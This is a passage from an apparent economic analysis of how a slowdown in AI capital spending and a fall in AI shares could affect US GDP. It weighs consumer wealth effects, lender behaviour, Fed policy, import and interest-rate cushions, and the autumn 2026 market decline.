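| 25% | $15 trillion | 1.2% of GDP | 0.4% of GDP |
| 35% | $21 trillion | 1.7% of GDP | 0.6% of GDP |
| 50% | $30 trillion | 2.4% of GDP | 0.9% of GDP |

Some of the lost spending would have gone on imports, and households would cut back over several quarters. Still, if they spent 2.7 cents less for each dollar of share wealth lost, a repeat of the 2000–2002 fall in the S&P 500 would reduce spending by about as much as the economy normally grows in a year. At 1 cent, the effect would be unpleasant but probably wouldn't cause a recession by itself. The disputed estimate of how much households spend from their share gains therefore matters more for this question than anything about data centres.

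Lenders could make a slowdown worse. According to 龙, Wood expects the credit markets to end the AI cycle, but the reversal Furman describes doesn't include a wave of defaults. If a large neocloud failed, its lenders might stop financing other builders, including those with paying customers. Spending would then fall faster than Capital Economics assumes, because Brown's argument about long construction times holds only if someone keeps paying the builders.

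The Fed may also be slower to help than it was in 2001 because of inflation, even though interest rates are well above zero and it has plenty of room to cut them. According to a summary on the Chinese site ifeng, most economists at the large banks expect two or three more rate rises over the next four months, and expect core inflation, which excludes food and energy, to still be between 2.4% and 2.7% at the end of 2027. Duprey (2026), in *The Fed Just Said AI May Be a Major Threat*, calls it a paradox that AI spending supports growth but also pushes the Fed towards tighter policy that could hurt the AI industry.

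An AI bust would lower inflation, because companies would stop bidding for memory chips, electricians and power. The Fed could cut interest rates with little hesitation. It would have a harder choice if energy prices kept inflation up while AI spending fell. Energy prices were back near their spring highs in late October, according to Lichtenberg, though Feroli expected petrol to get cheaper soon.

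Menzie Chinn writes on Econbrowser that a disorderly fall in markets would probably also increase uncertainty, and that this alone reduces spending. For example, a factory owner who has nothing to do with AI might delay buying a new machine until the outlook is clearer. This effect is hard to capture in models like Furman's because such panics are rare and differ from one another.

### What could make it milder

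A fall in imports would be the most dependable cushion against a slowdown in AI investment. Chinn argues that the end of the boom would barely change GDP if a dollar of lost investment reduces demand by about as much as a dollar of lost imports raises it. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that about two thirds of the cost of a typical AI training campus is computer equipment, most of which comes from abroad. A company that finished its buildings but put fewer servers in them would therefore mainly be cutting imports.

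Lower interest rates would also soften a slowdown, and long-term rates can fall before the Fed acts. Hatzius estimates that long-term rates have risen by about one percentage point across developed economies since early 2026, partly because of AI borrowing, and that this will reduce GDP by a cumulative 0.6% if it lasts. That is as much as Furman thinks the whole boom has added to the US economy. If the end of the boom reversed half of the rise in rates, it would add back about 0.3%.

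Housing would benefit most. Mortgage rates are close to 7%, which keeps buyers away and discourages owners with cheaper old mortgages from selling. *'The economy is increasingly reliant on AI gains'* (Wiseman, 2026) reported that investment in housing rose at a 2.8% annual rate in the second quarter of 2026, its first increase since the end of 2024. It could grow faster if rates fell and data centres stopped competing for electricians. But people who have just lost money on shares, or who fear for their jobs, may not want to buy a house even at a lower rate.

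A slow decline would also do less harm than a sudden one. Krugman thinks nervous lenders and angry local residents could let the bubble deflate instead of bursting, since companies would waste less money on data centres that nobody needs. Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, quotes a Wall Street veteran who calls such constraints "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". The argument is plausible for local opposition, which mostly delays projects, but less convincing for lenders, who often withdraw all at once.

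Finally, people would keep using the AI that companies have already built. Redwood expects this to raise US productivity by about 1% a year for several years. If she is right, one year of those gains would outweigh the entire drag she estimates from lower capex and share prices. The gains wouldn't help a builder who loses a job in 2028, however, and her productivity estimate is far more speculative than her estimate of the drag.

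### The fall in AI shares since October

Market declines in autumn 2026 have provided a partial test of these forecasts. The S&P 500 peaked in early October. By 5 November the Morningstar US Technology Index had fallen by around 9% in a month, after Amazon and Alphabet reported disappointing results and doubts grew about CoreWeave and other neoclouds. By 19 November the PHLX index of chip makers was 34% below its June peak, according to MarketWatch's *If the AI trade unwinds, other pillars holding up the U.S. economy* (2026).

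Chinn worked out what the fall might do to consumers. He took as a benchmark a loss of about $3 trillion in stock market value with no recovery in the fourth quarter. At 2.7 cents on the dollar:

$3 trillion × 0.027 = $81 billion a year

The loss would be about 0.25% of GDP, or roughly 0.35% of consumption. Consumption had grown by 2.5% in the year to the third quarter, so Chinn concluded that the loss would not be enough to make GDP shrink.

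Caldwell reports that the ten-year government yield fell by about 0.4 percentage points from its October peak as investors lowered their expectations for AI spending. Scaling Hatzius's estimate suggests that a lasting fall of that size would add about 0.24% to GDP, almost exactly what the share losses would subtract. The match is a coincidence, and Hatzius's estimate is for developed economies as a group, but it shows that lower interest rates can offset the effect of falling shares on GDP, at least when the fall in shares is modest.

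Shares outside technology did well over the same month, which suggests that investors expected weaker AI profits rather than a recession. In a survey from 20 October, the median forecaster put the chance of a recession within twelve months at 24%, which Caldwell considers low by historical standards.

Spending held up too. Consumption had grown at an annual rate of 3.8% in the second quarter, helped by the strong stock market. In mid-November, when chip shares had already fallen by a third, the Atlanta Fed's running estimate of fourth-quarter GDP growth was 3.2%. The banks made their forecasts of 1.9% to 2.5% growth for 2027 at the start of December, so those forecasts take most of the sell-off into account.

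Forecasters also still expect capex to rise in 2027. Even Redwood, one of the more pessimistic, expects it to fall only in 2028. Ajay Rajadhyaksha of Barclays calls the autumn fall in share prices a correction and thinks that overbuilding will eventually become a problem, but not in 2027. He adds that strong consumers and company profits would be "irrelevant" if the AI trade were unravelling, because falling shares would turn the wealth effect negative. Barclays, like Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, expects the S&P 500 to rise to around 8,700 in 2027, so its growth forecast of 2.4% assumes that the AI trade does not unravel.

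The test has been mild so far. Redwood's forecasts imply that the S&P 500 was only about 6% below its peak in early November, because other shares had offset much of the fall in technology. Households take several quarters to adjust their spending to a change in wealth, and builders are still working on projects that companies approved when money was easier to get. Chip shares lost a third of their value in the autumn without an immediate effect on growth. A broad market fall combined with a cut in capex, which Wood warned about in January, has not happened yet.
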